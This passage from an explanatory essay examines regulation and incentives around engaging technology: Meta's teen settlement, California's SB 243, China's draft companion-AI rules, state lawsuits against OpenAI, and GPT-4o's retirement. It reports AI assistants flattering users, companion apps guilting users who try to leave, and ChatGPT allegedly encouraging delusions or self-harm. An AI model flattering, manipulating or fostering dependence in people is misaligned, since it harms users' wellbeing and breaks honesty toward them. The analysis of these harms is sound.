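- offer a feed that isn't personalized

A judge signed the agreement the same day, giving Meta six months to make the changes, according to PPC Land (2026). The deal leaves infinite scroll alone. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) quotes a Stanford researcher who cited it as an example of a remaining problem. Most adults will see no change. After three years of litigation, the states obtained limits on how long teenagers can use the feed, but its basic design remains.

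The payments are modest for a company of Meta's size. Siegler (2026), in *Meta's Poke on the Wrist*, calculates that Meta earns the full $17.1 billion in revenue every 26 days. Meta has ten years to pay, so the annual cost is about 0.7% of its revenue. Its market value rose by about $50 billion after the news, probably because investors had feared something worse.

### Making rivals change too

About $5 billion of Meta's payment depends on whether its competitors accept similar rules. If they do, the daily limit for teenagers on Meta's apps drops to one hour and the overnight block grows to nine hours. Meta (2026) argues that the limits will be truly effective only if TikTok and YouTube adopt them too.

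Meta's argument serves its own interests, but it's also reasonable, because a company that gives up an engaging design loses less if its rivals have to give it up at the same time. A teenager who reaches the limit on Instagram can open TikTok, just as teenagers whom Character.AI turned away could move to another companion app.

Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, found no precedent for a company paying state officials a bounty to impose rules on its competitors. A month after Meta's settlement, TikTok made a similar deal with Alabama. TikTok pays the state $116.2 million at first and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle with the company. Keller considers TikTok's product commitments fairly weak compared with Meta's. If other states accept TikTok's terms, the common standard could be lower than the one Meta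 agreed to.

Keller also objects that these private deals let states obtain changes that the First Amendment might not allow them to impose by law, and that the people affected, including children, had no chance to challenge them. An agreement among competitors can undo a bad norm, but officials and companies could also use one to lock in a norm that users never wanted.

### Rules written for chatbots

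California was one of the first states to regulate companion chatbots. Its law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026 and covers AI systems that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It exempts bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service. The law may also cover general assistants that people confide in, but the boundary isn't clear.

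Under SB 243, an operator must tell people that they are talking to an AI if they could reasonably think otherwise. The operator must have a procedure for conversations about suicide and self-harm that includes referring people to crisis services. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexual images for them. Someone harmed by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

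The law does little about dependence. An early version of the bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from encouraging more use or giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, but legislators removed that section. The break reminder will also miss most heavy use, because it appears only after three hours in one sitting and people averaged about an hour a day on Character.AI. It also wouldn't prevent the "before you go" messages that De Freitas and colleagues tested, which worked after only five minutes.

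China's rules on humanlike AI services are more ambitious. The draft that its internet regulator published in December 2025 barred companies from designing services to addict users, control their psychology or replace their human relationships. Companies would have to look for signs of dependence and intervene when they found them, and remind people to pause after two hours of continuous use. They would also have to provide an easy way to exit and not obstruct users who wanted to leave. This requirement targets the companion apps that made people feel guilty for saying goodbye.

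However, a ban on harmful design goals would not cover harmful behavior that developers never set as a goal. The flattery in HH, the ChatGPT version that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, came from training on what users liked. Another part of China's draft may matter more, since it would stop companies from training models on users' conversations without separate consent. If that rule also covered thumbs-up ratings, a company that had paid to attract millions of users would need their consent before using their ratings to train its assistant.

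Rules about an assistant's manner are also hard to write because experts disagree about how an assistant should behave. In October 2025, OpenAI asked 170 physicians and psychologists to help assess ChatGPT's replies to people in distress. They disagreed about whether a reply was desirable as much as 29% of the time, according to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*. A regulator can much more easily check whether a reminder appeared after three hours than whether a reply was too warm.

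### What a lawsuit does to profit

Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida did so in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. According to their complaints, ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and either helped people plan suicide or violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI points to its protections for younger users and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry. The October cases are less than two months old, so it is too early to know what a court will order.

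The threat of paying damages can still change which behavior is more profitable. In the earlier example, each user of an engaging assistant was worth $12 to its maker, while each user of a restrained one was worth $6.67. Suppose that for every million users, the engaging behavior leads to one award of $6 million, the total in the Los Angeles case. This costs the maker $6 per user, which reduces the value of each user of the engaging assistant to $6, less than that of a user of the restrained one.

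| Successful claims of $6 million | Cost per user | Value of a user of the engaging assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $12.00 |
| One per 10 million users | $0.60 | $11.40 |
| One per 2 million users | $3.00 | $9.00 |
| One per million users | $6.00 | $6.00 |

Whether this deters a company depends mostly on how many of the people it harms can win in court. With 1.2 billion users, one successful claim per million would mean 1,200 awards, costing $7.2 billion. But someone whose marriage ended after months of one-sided advice may never connect the two, and would struggle to prove the link if they did. Liability is therefore likely to do more to prevent rare, terrible outcomes than everyday flattery. SB 243's $1,000 minimum would do little by itself, since about one user in 190 would have to collect it to close the gap between the two assistants.

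A payment for past harm also discourages a behavior only if the company expects to pay again if it continues. AI companies may have more reason to expect that than social networks did. Section 230 protects platforms from claims over other people's posts, but it may protect AI companies less because an assistant writes its own replies.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on the same day. Many users protested, mostly on Reddit. According to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, OpenAI restored GPT-4o within 24 hours, but only for paying customers.

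The protest surprised the company. In *OpenAI Seems Really Confused About Why People Use ChatGPT*, Al-Sibai quotes Turley, the head of ChatGPT, calling people's passion for their preferred model "quite remarkable". Some users were equally insistent that GPT-5 was better. That October, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

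On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in two weeks, reporting that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day (OpenAI, 2026). Users protested again, partly because they found the newer model cold (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). This time OpenAI didn't give in, and it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13.

The 0.1% of users who still chose GPT-4o could be as many as 800,000 people, if OpenAI calculated that share from its 800 million weekly users. Only paying customers could choose the old model, and they had to pick it from a menu. 800,000 people would be about 2% of the 35 million who reportedly subscribed in October 2025. Some free users would presumably have kept GPT-4o too if they could.

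Even so, nearly everyone who had used GPT-4o as the default accepted its replacement, or at least didn't bother to avoid it. OpenAI benefited from the same inattention that kept some people on Bing after the payments stopped. A company that controls the default can use it to remove a behavior as well as to spread one.

But later models kept some of GPT-4o's manner. OpenAI wrote that feedback from people who missed the model had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It gave both more personality and added settings for warmth and enthusiasm. An assistant can be warm without flattering people, and can kindly tell someone their plan won't work. The protesters lost GPT-4o but influenced the models that hundreds of millions of other people got next.

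### Locked in, or only persistent?

OpenAI could replace GPT-4o in a day because ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's own computers. Meta could change Instagram's software to remove infinite scroll almost as quickly, but many people outside Meta have built their work around the feed. Creators have learned which posts do well in it and depend on the audiences it brings them, and advertisers pay for places in it. Websites had likewise built their business around third-party cookies. In contrast, hardly anyone outside OpenAI would have to rebuild anything if ChatGPT became less flattering.

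The main exception is businesses that have built products on a particular model. OpenAI kept GPT-4o available to developers when it removed the model from ChatGPT, and it did the same with GPT-5.1, according to its help page *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. ChatGPT users lost GPT-5.1 in March 2026, four months after its release. By comparison, Chrome has accepted third-party cookies by default since 2008.

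Companies can also retrain a behavior fairly fast when they decide to. OpenAI told Platformer that it had made replies that broke its own mental health guidelines 65% to 80% less common between August and October 2025. When people said they preferred ChatGPT to humans, it now gently reminded them what other people can offer. But the example reply OpenAI published ended by asking what made conversations with ChatGPT feel better than talking to people. Platformer's columnist thought this was an odd way to discourage dependence.

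Flattery and the other visible habits of assistants look persistent rather than locked in, at least for now. They persist because some users want them, not because of a technical obstacle. A small group of these users is deeply attached and very vocal, and managers with a target for daily users have a reason to listen to that group. OpenAI's "Code Orange" came only two months after it made ChatGPT less validating.

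Competition could still make these habits harder to leave. If every assistant is agreeable and each company believes it would lose users by changing first, all of them may stay agreeable even if most would rather change together. Companies would then be locked in even though any of them could retrain its model within weeks. Meta's settlement was an attempt to solve this problem for teenagers' time on social media. AI companies have no comparable agreement about flattery, and writing one would be harder because excessive praise is harder to measure than compliance with a two-hour limit.
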